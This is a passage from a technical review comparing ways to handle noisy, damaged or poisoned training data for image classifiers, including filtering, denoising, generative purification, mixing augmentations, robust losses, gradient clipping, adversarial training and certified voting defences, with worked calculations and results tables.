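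Whether damaged examples are deleted, kept or repaired matters little when there are few of them. As an illustration, assume a network has 5% error, with β = 0.35 from the earlier learning-curve estimate, $w$ = 0.3 and an invented $w_r$ of 0.6. At ε = 10%, the accuracy loss is 0.19 points after deletion, 0.13 if the examples are kept as they are and 0.07 after repair. At ε = 50%, the losses are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 points, respectively.

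False alarms can tip the balance against repair, because repairing an undamaged image removes some of its detail. If a share $\pi$ of the flagged images are really corrupted, and a clean image is worth $w_c$ after an unnecessary repair, then repairing all flagged images is better than leaving them alone when

$$\pi\,(w_r-w)>(1-\pi)(1-w_c).$$

With the values above and $w_c$ = 0.8, at least 40% of the flagged images must be corrupted. The detector in the earlier example would meet that condition at ε = 5%, where 71% of flagged images were corrupted, but not at ε = 1%, where 32% were.

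### Median filtering of isolated errors

The median filter described earlier often uses a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 pixels. Suppose the top bit of the central value flips in one colour channel of a smooth area:

$$\begin{pmatrix}118&121&124\\119&122&125\\120&123&126\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}118&121&124\\119&250&125\\120&123&126\end{pmatrix}$$

The damaged patch contains, in ascending order, 118, 119, 120, 121, 123, 124, 125, 126 and 250. The filter replaces 250 with the median, 123, which is one level from the original 122. Averaging would give 136, because the wrong value pulls the mean upwards.

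If the errors are known to be bit flips, a program can often recover the exact value. Flipping one bit of 250 gives eight candidates: 122, 186, 218, 234, 242, 254, 248 and 251. Only 122 is close to the median, so it is almost certainly the original. Flips in the lowest bits are harder to find because natural texture varies by similar amounts, but they do little damage.

The same filter removes real detail that is only one pixel wide, which in a CIFAR-10 image may be a ship's mast or a deer's leg. On a thin bright line against a dark background, three of the nine values are bright and six are dark, so the median is dark and the line disappears. The filter preserves straight edges but rounds off corners, because only four of the nine values around the corner pixel of a bright square are bright.

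Filtering only the values that differ sharply from their neighbours, say by more than 100 levels, avoids most of this harm. At a bit error rate of $p$ = 1%, the filter would leave about 99% of the values in a smooth picture unchanged.

Nazaré, Paranhos da Costa and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Noisy Images*, compared networks trained on noisy images with networks trained on repaired ones. They added noise to every image (ε = 1), then repaired salt-and-pepper noise with a 3 by 3 median filter and Gaussian noise with non-local means denoising. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for test images given the same noise and repair (if any) as the training images. A network trained and tested on clean images scored 81.9%.

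| Noise | Level | Noisy images | Repaired images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper | 10% of pixels | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| same | 30% | 60.9 | 71.4 |
| same | 50% | 54.0 | 66.3 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.039 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| same | σ = 0.118 | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| same | σ = 0.196 | 66.1 | 62.8 |

The median filter helped even when half the pixels were black or white specks. In mid-grey areas, it outputs a speck only when at least five of the nine pixels in a patch are specks of the same colour. If the two colours are equally common, this happens about 5% of the time for each, so the filter reduces the share of specks from 50% to roughly 10%.

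The test images were also damaged, so the filter improved them too, and these results therefore do not measure accuracy loss as defined here. Filtering may help less when the test images are clean, since the specks that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues left in their training images lowered accuracy on clean test images by only one or two points.

### Denoising Gaussian noise

Averaging nine neighbouring pixels cuts independent Gaussian noise to a third, but it also mixes in neighbours whose true values differ. If the true average of the patch differs from the true central value by $b$, the expected squared error after averaging is $b^2+\sigma^2/9$, compared with $\sigma^2$ before. Averaging therefore helps when

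$$|b|<\sigma\sqrt{8/9}\approx0.94\,\sigma.$$

At σ = 0.1 the limit is 24 grey levels, and most parts of a picture stay within it. At σ = 0.02 the limit is 5 levels, so averaging would damage much of the texture.

Non-local means chooses more carefully which pixels to average. Paranhos da Costa, Contato and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical study on the effects of different types of noise*, describe it as a weighted average over a search window around each pixel. The weight of pixel $j$ in the new value of pixel $i$ is proportional to

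$$e^{-\|P_i-P_j\|^2/h^2},$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the small patches around the two pixels and $h$ sets the strength of the smoothing. A pixel on a dark stripe is thus averaged mainly with others on similar stripes.

Denoising with non-local means lowered accuracy in most of Nazaré and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. At the strongest noise level, it reduced the mean squared error of the CIFAR-10 images by about 65%, but accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Nazaré and colleagues suggest that smoothing removed relevant detail and that other settings might work better. The filter compared patches 7 pixels wide, more than a fifth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

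A convolutional network can also learn smoothing filters suited to the task, so smoothing the images first may only remove information. Older classifiers cannot learn such filters. When Paranhos da Costa and colleagues gave a linear classifier hand-designed summaries of texture and edges, denoising both the training and test images slightly improved its results, but they remained below those for clean images.

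A learned denoiser is a neural network that turns noisy images into clean ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes training one by adding Gaussian noise to clean images and minimising the squared difference between the denoiser's output and the original image. The study used a separate denoiser for each noise level.

Minimising squared error makes a denoiser return the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy image. Fleuret, in *Denoising autoencoders*, illustrates the drawback with points on a circle that has a gap. A noisy point near the gap could have come from either end, so the denoiser puts it in the middle, where no real points lie. If a noisy patch could be fur or grass, the average may be a smooth blur that resembles neither. To help an existing classifier cope with noisy inputs, *Denoised Smoothing* found it better to train the denoiser so that the classifier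 would give the right answer on the denoised image.

Learned denoisers have had more success than non-local means. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer added noise to all CIFAR-10 training and test images. A ResNet-18 trained and tested on denoised versions had a lower error than one trained and tested on the noisy images. As the training set grew, the relative reduction in error first rose and then fell, and its peak was higher for noise of σ = 0.25 than for σ = 0.4. The denoiser had learned from 15,000 other CIFAR-10 images, clean but unlabelled. A denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results.

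The title refers to a theorem that processing cannot add information about the class, so a perfect classifier gains nothing from denoising. A real classifier has to learn from limited data, and removing irrelevant variation makes that easier. Turgeman and Tirer prove this for two classes with normally distributed features and a rule that picks the class with the nearer estimated centre. With $N$ examples per class and $d$ features, the error is approximately

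$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)}}\right),$$

leaving out a term that shrinks as $1/N^2$. Here $\sqrt S$ is half the distance between the class centres divided by the spread of each feature within a class. Their processing step lowers $d$ without changing $S$. With $\sqrt S$ = 1.5, cutting 2,000 features to 1,000 lowers the error from 13.8% to 10.6% for 500 examples per class, but only from 6.8% to 6.7% for 50,000.

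### Smoothed training images and sharp test images

A network trained only on smoothed images never learns the fine detail that sharp test images contain. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues measured this effect by blurring CIFAR-10 training images and testing on sharp ones. A blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels left accuracy near 92%, but blurs of 1 and 2 pixels lowered it by around 20%. Averaging over 3 by 3 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.8 pixels, which falls between the harmless and harmful settings. Heavy smoothing of every training image could reduce accuracy far more than leaving light noise in place.

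The mismatch should be much smaller if only a few flagged images are smoothed, since the network still learns fine detail from the rest. Another solution is to apply the same filter to the test images, but this removes detail from them too. In Paranhos da Costa and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained on denoised images also did badly on noisy ones. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that the best training noise for noisy MNIST images was close to the test noise.

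For the same reason, restoring images only when the classifier is in use has mixed results. *Learning degraded image classification with restoration data fidelity* (2021) reports that restoration helped a classifier trained on clean images but hurt one trained on degraded images. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018), which covers haze, motion blur and lens distortion, reports that training and testing directly on degraded images gave better accuracy than training on clear images and restoring the test images.

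In tables of measurements, rounding values into broad categories can limit the effect of noise. If a program replaces each value with its decile, the tenth of the data in which it falls, small errors matter only for values near a boundary between deciles. *Improving Noise Robustness through Abstractions and its Impact on Machine Learning* (2024) tested this kind of simplification on four datasets, training on noisy data and testing on clean data. Noise generally changed accuracy less with simplified data than with raw data, although on one dataset the change was about the same.

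Few if any experiments compare keeping, denoising and deleting noisy training images using the same clean test images. None of the denoising studies above includes deletion as a baseline, and most also add noise to the test images. The best way to handle a partly corrupted image set therefore remains uncertain.

### Filling in missing words

Text offers clearer evidence, because a placeholder can mark where a word is missing. In the language tasks described earlier, Liu and Ma hid random words in the training sentences, then tried two ways of filling the gaps. One used BERT, which predicts a missing word from the sentence around it. The other used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related uses. It filled each gap with a word whose vector resembled those of the neighbouring words.

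With 30% of words missing, filling the gaps with BERT raised the score by 0.046 (standard error 0.0043), a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. Filling them with word vectors lowered the score. A word related to its neighbours often does not fit the sentence, as with "movie" after "the film was not".

Liu and Ma used only a tenth of the data for the BERT test, so its starting score was probably lower than the earlier 0.428 for 30% missing words. The gain from BERT should not be added to that earlier score, because the sum, 0.474, would exceed the 0.467 measured with no words missing.

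To find out how accurate a repair has to be, they simulated one with an adjustable error rate. Their program filled each gap with the correct word, except that with probability $q$ it inserted a random word instead. If $p$ is the share of words missing, the benefit of repair is

$$A(p,q)=\tilde S(p,q)-S(p),$$

where $\tilde S$ is the score after filling in and $S$ the score with the gaps left open. The boundary between helpful and harmful repair is the line where $A$ = 0.

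For $p$ up to 0.4, the boundary stayed near $q$ = 0.68, so repair helped even when about two thirds of the inserted words were wrong. If each correct word adds a fixed benefit and each wrong one a fixed harm, this boundary implies that the harm was 0.32/0.68, or about 47%, of the benefit. Above $p$ = 0.4, the boundary rose along an S-shaped curve centred near $p$ = 0.7, so repair could be even less accurate and still help.

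The boundary was much lower in the traffic-light task, so repair had to be far more accurate to help. The data did not show which vehicles were missing, so the program had to consider every empty stretch of road and could add vehicles that did not exist. A simple rule that filled gaps between detected vehicles lowered the score by 22 (standard error 15), which is not a significant difference. Image repair may also depend on whether the program can locate the damaged pixels.

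Real repair methods make more mistakes as more words go missing, because they have less context. Their mistakes are also not random words, so Liu and Ma caution that the simulated boundary may not fully describe practical methods.

### Purifying whole training sets with generative models

Generative purification passes every training image through a model that has learned what natural images look like. This should remove the alteration while preserving the object. The methods below were tested against optimised poison, not random bit flips or Gaussian noise.

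*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compresses each CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 stored ones, and rebuilds the image from the result. A second network, trained to tell real images from rebuilt ones, pushes the output to look realistic. The grid can carry only 64 × 9 = 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original image, which leaves little room for a faint poison pattern.

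*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a slower process. One version assigns each image an energy, which is low for natural-looking images, and moves the image towards lower energy in about 150 small, slightly random steps. Another adds some noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, also compress and rebuild the images. Their method, D-VAE, additionally estimates the poison pattern, partly from features shared within each class, and subtracts it. D-VAE needs no clean images.

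The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks.

| Study | Poison | Training images altered | Without purification | With purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and colleagues | Gradient Matching | 1% | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| same | Narcissus | 1% | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| same | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | a small share | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Bhat and colleagues, energy version | Gradient Matching | 1% | 94.8 | 93.0 |
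| same | NTGA | all | 11.5 | 85.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, D-VAE | average of eight kinds | all | 15.7 | 90.0 |
| same | none | none | 94.6 | 93.3 |

The first three poisons aim to make a network misclassify chosen images or images with a hidden trigger, so they cause little accuracy loss. PureVQ-GAN cut their success rates from about 45% to between 0% and 1.6%. NTGA and the eight kinds of poison tested with D-VAE are meant to stop a network from learning anything useful. Purification recovered most of the accuracy lost to these poisons, but a median filter raised accuracy under NTGA only to 28.4%.

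Branch and colleagues report a reconstruction quality for PureVQ-GAN that implies a typical error below 2.6 grey levels, which is surprisingly small for an image rebuilt from 576 bits. Their model has 300 million weights and may have memorised many of the training images, in which case it could reconstruct new images less accurately.

It is unclear how well these methods would repair random damage. D-VAE relies largely on poison patterns that are predictable from the class, and sample-wise noise has no such pattern to subtract. Diffusion models may be better suited to Gaussian noise because they learn to remove it. Training them usually requires many clean images, although *ECLIPSE* (2024) trains one for poison removal from a very small clean set.

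Purifying an unpoisoned training set also lowers accuracy. In the same tests, D-VAE lowered it by 1.3 points, a diffusion method by 5.0 and JPEG compression by 9.1. Light random noise in a tenth of the images might lower accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so purifying the whole set would probably lower it more than the noise does.

Purifying only the suspicious images reduces the loss of accuracy. Against a stronger version of Narcissus, Bhat and colleagues purified only the images with the highest energy and reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 86% after purifying every image. The attack's average success rate was 5.7%, compared with 5.2% and 7.4% for the two versions that purified every image.

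## Training methods that limit the harm

Robust training limits the influence of corrupted examples without first identifying them all. Most such methods reduce accuracy somewhat on clean data, so where random noise has lowered accuracy by a point or less, they will often lose more than they recover. They are more useful against wrong labels, patterns linked to the class and optimised poison. The experiments below used those kinds of corruption, so the claims about random bit flips and Gaussian noise are inferred from how each method works.

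### Mixing training images

Mixup trains a network on blends of images. For each blend, the program picks two training examples at random, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1, and averages both the images and the labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Mixup blends two images and their labels. Each label is a list of class probabilities, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. If λ, the share of the original image that is kept, is 0.75, the rectangle in a CIFAR-10 image is 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture. Cutout blacks out a rectangle and leaves the label unchanged. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

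Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. The attack was Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching method that tries to make a network misclassify one chosen image. It succeeded in 90% of runs against ordinary training, 45% against mixup, which blends two images, and 5% against a version that blends four. Accuracy on clean images was 92.1% with ordinary training, 91.5% with mixup and 87.5% with the four-image version. The claim of no accuracy tradeoff is therefore roughly true of two-image blends, but blending four images lowered accuracy by 4.6 points.

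Unlike a random fault, an attacker can tailor the poison to the defence. Attacks tailored this way succeeded in 72% of runs against ordinary mixup and 55% against the four-image version, but these rates are imprecise because each comes from about 20 runs.

Borgnia and colleagues also put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on every training image of one class. Accuracy on clean test images was 85% with ordinary training and 94% with CutMix. The patched class makes up 10% of the test set, so the ordinary network had probably learned to recognise that class almost entirely by its patch. When images from another class carried the patch, the ordinary network assigned 100% of them to the patched class, compared with 36% for the network trained with CutMix. Mixup changed neither the clean accuracy nor the share of patched images misclassified this way.

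Blending scales the pattern and the label by the same proportion, which helps to explain the difference. A blend that is 70% cat contains the cat class's pattern at 70% strength, and its label is also 70% cat, so the pattern still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix can remove a small patch while leaving most of the cat, and the network then has to use the rest of the picture. A faint pattern spread over the whole image would be harder to remove because every remaining piece still contains part of it, so CutMix would probably be less effective against the class-wise noise described earlier than it was against a patch.

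*DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a similar result for CutMix, which lowered a backdoor attack's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1% and kept clean accuracy close to that of a network trained on clean data. Mixup did worse in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which used it to remove backdoors from networks that already had them. Mixup cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 68% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.7% to 80.3%. Another attack still succeeded 96% of the time after mixup, and clean accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

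Mixup is unlikely to help much with sample-wise Gaussian noise. A noisy image with weight λ contributes λ(x + σz) to the blend, so the ratio of its signal to its noise stays the same. CutMix leaves the noise at full strength in the part of the image it keeps. Both methods make stored noise harder to memorise, because a damaged image appears with a different partner each time. But memorised noise images seem to do little harm, so the main reason to use mixing on randomly corrupted data is that it may improve accuracy on clean data anyway.

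### Training repeatedly on the lowest-loss examples

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, combine filtering with training. Their method relies on a network fitting clean examples sooner than bad ones:

1. Train a network on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss on each example and keep a fixed share with the lowest losses.
3. Train a new network from a random start on those examples only.
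4. Use the new network to score the whole dataset again, and repeat for several rounds.

An example dropped in one round can return in the next if the new network fits it well. For linear models, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, apart from a term due to measurement noise. The proof requires that enough of the examples are clean and that the program keeps fewer examples than there are clean ones. It allows errors in the outputs but none in the inputs.

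Their classification experiments are also about wrong labels. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, when a randomly chosen share of the labels was wrong. The number of images the program kept was the number correctly labelled minus 5% of the dataset, to imitate a user who does not know the exact share of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Trained on everything | Trimmed loss | Deletion baseline |
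|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.1 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| 30% | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| 70% | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |

Trimming recovered most of the lost accuracy until more than half the labels were wrong. It is much less useful when the corruption does little harm. In a test on 3,000 MNIST digits with 10% wrong labels, accuracy was 92.5% without trimming and 92.4% with it.

Trimming too much lowered accuracy, which fell to 90.3% when the program kept only 75% of those 3,000 digits. In another test, a network trained on 2,100 randomly chosen, correctly labelled digits reached 92.8%. The trimmed set was larger, at 2,250 digits, so its size cannot explain the lower accuracy, and it probably contained few wrong labels. The likely cause is that removing the digits with the highest losses removes unusual handwriting as well as wrong labels, and a network that never trains on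 unusual digits will misread them in the test.

Like any filter based on loss, the method also fails once the network has memorised the bad examples. Shen and Sanghavi saw this with a backdoor attack, against which the defence performed poorly without early stopping. When they stopped the first four rounds of training early, the attack's success rate fell from 96–98% to about 1%.

Random input noise shows both weaknesses. The method keeps many lightly noisy images because their losses are low, and removes difficult clean ones. Images of pure noise have high losses early on and are easier to remove, but even perfect removal only reaches the deletion baseline, which is close to the accuracy with those images left in. The method also multiplies the computation needed for training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used four shortened rounds followed by four full ones.

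### Loss functions with an upper limit

The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a confidently misclassified example can dominate a batch. A bounded loss caps what any one example can add. The simplest is

$$\ell=1-q,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Its largest possible value is 1.

This loss was built for wrong labels, and a short calculation shows why it suits them. With ten classes, the losses for the ten possible labels of one image always add up to 9. Suppose a fraction ε of labels is wrong, at random, and let $q$ now be the probability of the true class. The expected loss is

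$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-q)+\frac{\varepsilon}{9}\big[9-(1-q)\big]=\varepsilon+\left(1-\frac{10\varepsilon}{9}\right)(1-q).$$

Let ε be the probability that a label in a ten-class dataset is replaced by one of the other nine, chosen uniformly at random. If a loss function's values over the ten labels always add up to the same constant, the expected loss with noisy labels is a constant plus a multiple of the expected loss with correct labels. This multiple is positive as long as ε is below 0.9, so with unlimited data the same network minimises both. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its losses over the ten labels do not add up to a constant.

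The drawback of the bounded loss is that it slows learning. Under cross-entropy, a training step pushes the score of the labelled class up with strength $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives that class. Under the bounded loss, the strength is $q(1-q)$. For an example with $q$ = 0.01, that is 0.0099 instead of 0.99, a hundred times weaker. The weaker push helps if the label is wrong, but it also slows learning from difficult images that are correctly labelled. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so learning also starts about ten times more slowly unless the step size is raised.

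The loss $(1-q^\gamma)/\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives the labelled class, is a compromise between cross-entropy and the bounded loss $1-q$. It approaches cross-entropy as γ approaches 0 and equals the bounded loss at γ = 1. Its gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit has size $q^\gamma(1-q)$. With γ = 0.7, an example with $q$ = 0.01 has a gradient of about 0.04, which is small but about four times as large as under the bounded loss.

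The benefit calculated above does not apply when the inputs are noisy and the labels are correct, because there are no wrong labels to cancel. A bounded loss would discourage the network from memorising pure noise, but the network would also learn less from difficult clean images, so the net gain is likely to be small or negative. A bounded loss also does not protect against the enormous values that bit flips can produce in floating-point data, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value and can be enormous even when the loss is at most 1.

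### Gradient clipping with added noise

Clipping limits the gradient itself. The program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in a batch and shortens any that is longer than a chosen limit $C$:

$$g_i\;\rightarrow\; g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) shortens each example's gradient to length $C$ if it is longer than that. It then averages the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the weights. Researchers designed it to protect the privacy of people in the training data. With $C$ = 4 and a batch of 300, one example can shift the average gradient by at most 4/300 in any step, whatever its pixels or label.

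Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisoned examples tend to have gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in a different direction. Clipping limits the length. They tested clipping on a linear classifier that separates dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST, with up to 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones (ε = 29%).

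At the highest level of random label flips, accuracy fell by a relative 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with $C$ = 4. The improvement is at most 1.7 points on 2,000 test images, which is not far above what chance could produce. Adding noise to the gradients did not help further. Against the optimised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, clipping with $C$ = 2 increased the relative fall in accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%.

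The noise that DP-SGD adds can substantially reduce accuracy. When Borgnia and colleagues used DP-SGD against the Witches' Brew attack, a noise setting of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and the attack's success rate only from 90% to 77%. A setting of 0.05 nearly eliminated the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 10.5 points. The attack's success rate rose back to 40% when the attacker accounted for the defence.

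Gradient clipping helps little with noisy images that have correct labels. Their gradients may be somewhat longer than average, but they do not consistently point the wrong way, and clipping also shortens the gradients of difficult clean images. Clipping can help with a very large but finite floating-point value, though not once the gradient contains infinity. The range check described earlier avoids both problems.

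### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify each image correctly even after the worst small change to it. If no pixel value may change by more than δ, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\delta}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_i+d),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x'_i$ is the training image, which may already be corrupted, and $\|d\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. For each batch, the program adjusts the images in several small steps that raise the loss, keeping the total change to each pixel value within δ. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the adjusted images. With ten adjustment steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

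The objective gives some protection against altered training data. Suppose someone has changed each clean image $x_i$ by at most δ per pixel value to produce $x'_i$. The clean image is then among those that the inner maximisation considers, so

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\le\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_i+d),y_i\big).$$

A network with a low adversarial loss on the altered images must also have a low loss on the clean originals, even though it never trained on them.

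This applies to the faint class-wise noise described earlier, which changes each value by at most 8 grey levels. With δ set to 8 levels, the adversary can subtract the pattern completely, so the pattern no longer reliably lowers the training loss and the network has to learn from the picture. The inequality guarantees success only if the network reaches a low adversarial loss, which is hard on photographs.

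Random noise of practical strength is far too large for this argument to apply. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 changes at least one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.36. If the limit δ were that large, the adversary could turn every value between 0.14 and 0.86 into mid-grey (0.5). Flipping the top bit changes a value by 128 levels, and with δ at 128 levels the adversary could turn any picture into a uniform grey that no network could classify.

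Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, connects it to a penalty on the steepness of the loss, similar to Bishop's penalty for input noise. When the limit δ applies to the total distance between two images, the worst-case loss is, for small δ, approximately

$$\ell(x)+\delta\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|.$$

Granziol studied a closely related penalty, the squared steepness. In a simplified model of very wide networks, the penalty always reduced the network's ability to fit the training data. In experiments with backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty weakened the attack but always lowered test accuracy. Training on noisy images already favours less steep outputs, so adversarial training would add to an effect the noise already has.

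### Voting among models trained on separate data

The methods described so far may work well in tests but rarely guarantee anything about a given prediction. A certified defence provides a proof that no corruption within a stated limit could have changed the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with such a proof.

Deep partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of many groups and trains a separate model on each group. The models then vote on how to classify an image. A corrupted example can influence only the model trained on its group, so Levine and Feizi can prove the method's robustness by counting the votes that corrupted examples could change.

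Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 150 for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. An attacker who inserts or deletes one training example affects one group, and at worst turns one cat vote into a dog vote. This shrinks the lead of 90 votes by two. After $r$ such changes, "cat" still wins if

$$150-r>60+r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r<45.$$

With 44 changes the vote is at worst 106 to 104, but 45 could tie it at 105 each, and the answer would then depend on the tie-breaking rule. The proof holds for any learning method and any kind of corruption, including class-wise noise, provided each model's training depends only on its own group.

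If the rule assigns examples by a hash of their contents, a modified image may move to a different group and so affect two models. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) therefore allows for up to $2m$ affected groups when $m$ examples change. In the example above, the vote is then safe against 22 modified images instead of 44. If the rule uses a permanent identifier that the corruption doesn't change, a modified image stays in its group and affects only one model. Position in a list is a poor identifier where deletions are possible, because deleting one item shifts all those after it.

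The guarantee covers only 22 modified images, or 0.04% of CIFAR-10, so it is of little use when corruption is widespread. If a fault damages 10% of the dataset, each group of 200 images contains about 20 damaged ones, and nearly every model is affected. The vote may well remain correct, since randomly damaged images seldom push a model towards a particular wrong answer, but the guarantee no longer applies.

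Voting also reduces accuracy, because each of the 250 models is trained on only 200 images. The earlier power law with β = 0.35 is unreliable over such a wide range, but it roughly suggests an error of 35% for a single model, compared with 5% for a network trained on the full dataset. Voting corrects some of individual models' mistakes, but not those that most of the models share.

### Voting with random subsets and noise

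Some certified defences draw a random subset of the data for each model instead of dividing it into fixed groups. If $m$ of the $n$ examples may be modified and each model trains on $k$ random draws, the probability that a model sees at least one modified example is

$$P=1-\left(1-\frac mn\right)^k.$$

The winning class is safe if its share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2P$. With 1% of the examples modified and a subset size of $k$ = 30, $P$ is 26%, so the winner needs a lead of more than 52 percentage points. With $k$ = 100, $P$ is 63% and no lead is large enough. Using larger subsets therefore weakens the guarantee, although it produces better models.

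In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) reduce this drawback when part of the data is known to be clean. Every model trains on all the trusted examples plus a random subset of the rest. They also found that small subsets often contain too many examples of one class, which makes the models favour it, so they rebalance the classes during training. They count deleting one example and inserting another as a single modification.

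The rule above assumes that one modified example can give an attacker complete control of a model. Rose and Oprea weaken this assumption when the changes to each image are limited in size. Their program draws a random subset, adds Gaussian or other noise to the images (and in some tests to the labels), and trains a model. It repeats this to train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The added noise partly hides the attacker's changes, so a model trained on a modified image is not automatically counted as being under the attacker's complete control.

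The test used images of the digits 1 and 7 and an attacker who could alter both training and test images, each by a straight-line distance of at most 1. With 2% of the training set poisoned, certified accuracy was over 45%, while an earlier method that adds noise without drawing subsets gave no useful guarantee beyond 0.5%. The result is a technical advance but weak protection in practice, because a program that always answered "one" would be right on about half of these test images however the training data was poisoned.

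A distance limit of 1 is also small compared with ordinary random noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves a 784-pixel MNIST image by about 28σ, so the limit corresponds to σ = 0.036. In a separate MNIST test, Rose and Oprea found that once the limit reached 2, or σ = 0.071, their guarantee was nearly as weak as one for unlimited changes. On CIFAR-10 they used a limit of 0.5, which corresponds to σ = 0.009.

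These comparisons show part of the accuracy loss on clean data. When no examples were poisoned, voting was always more accurate without added noise. Label noise was especially harmful, and it improved on plain voting only in the two-class tasks.

### Bounding the weights during training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single network instead of thousands. Alongside ordinary training, their program calculates the range of values each weight could have reached if someone had altered the data within a given limit.

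Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the batch's gradient for that weight is 0.2. Ordinary training moves the weight to 0.48. If altered data could have made the gradient anything from 0.1 to 0.4, the weight could have ended up anywhere from 0.46 to 0.49. The next step has to allow for every weight in that range as well as new alterations, so the range tends to widen. After training, the program computes the lowest and highest scores each class could receive for a test image. The prediction is certified if the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score.

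For changes of limited size, this analysis doesn't alter the trained network and usually takes less than twice the normal training time. However, it only calculates a limit on the harm and doesn't reduce it. Useful limits often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual, which may reduce accuracy. The ranges are also loose because the calculation assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no single set of changes could produce. They are even looser for deep networks and for tasks with more than two classes.

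Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, updating it with new images in batches of 6,000. When about 500 images per batch could change by up to 0.02 per pixel value, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about the accuracy before the update, so the method could no longer guarantee that the new data had helped. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 typically changes values by five times that limit. In an MNIST test with flipped labels, the method never gave better guarantees than partition voting, which used 3,000 models.

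### Costs and gains compared

The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images after training on corrupted data, with and without each defence. The random corruption in the table consists of wrong labels. "Deliberate" corruption covers optimised poison and backdoor patches, for which the last column gives the attack's success rate.

| Study | Defence | Corruption | Random or deliberate | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change, points | Attack success |
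|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Sanghavi | Trimmed loss | 10% wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | random | 86.1 | 90.3 | +4.2 | – |
| same | Trimmed loss | 10% wrong labels, 3,000 MNIST digits | random | 92.5 | 92.4 | −0.1 | – |
| same | Trimmed loss, keeping only 75% | same | random | 92.5 | 90.3 | −2.3 | – |
| Borgnia and colleagues | CutMix | patch on all of one CIFAR-10 class | deliberate | 85 | 94 | +9 | 100% to 36% |
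| same | Mixup | 1% Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | deliberate | 92.1 | 91.5 | −0.6 | 90% to 45% |
| same | CutMix | same | deliberate | 92.1 | 91.6 | −0.5 | 90% to 75% |
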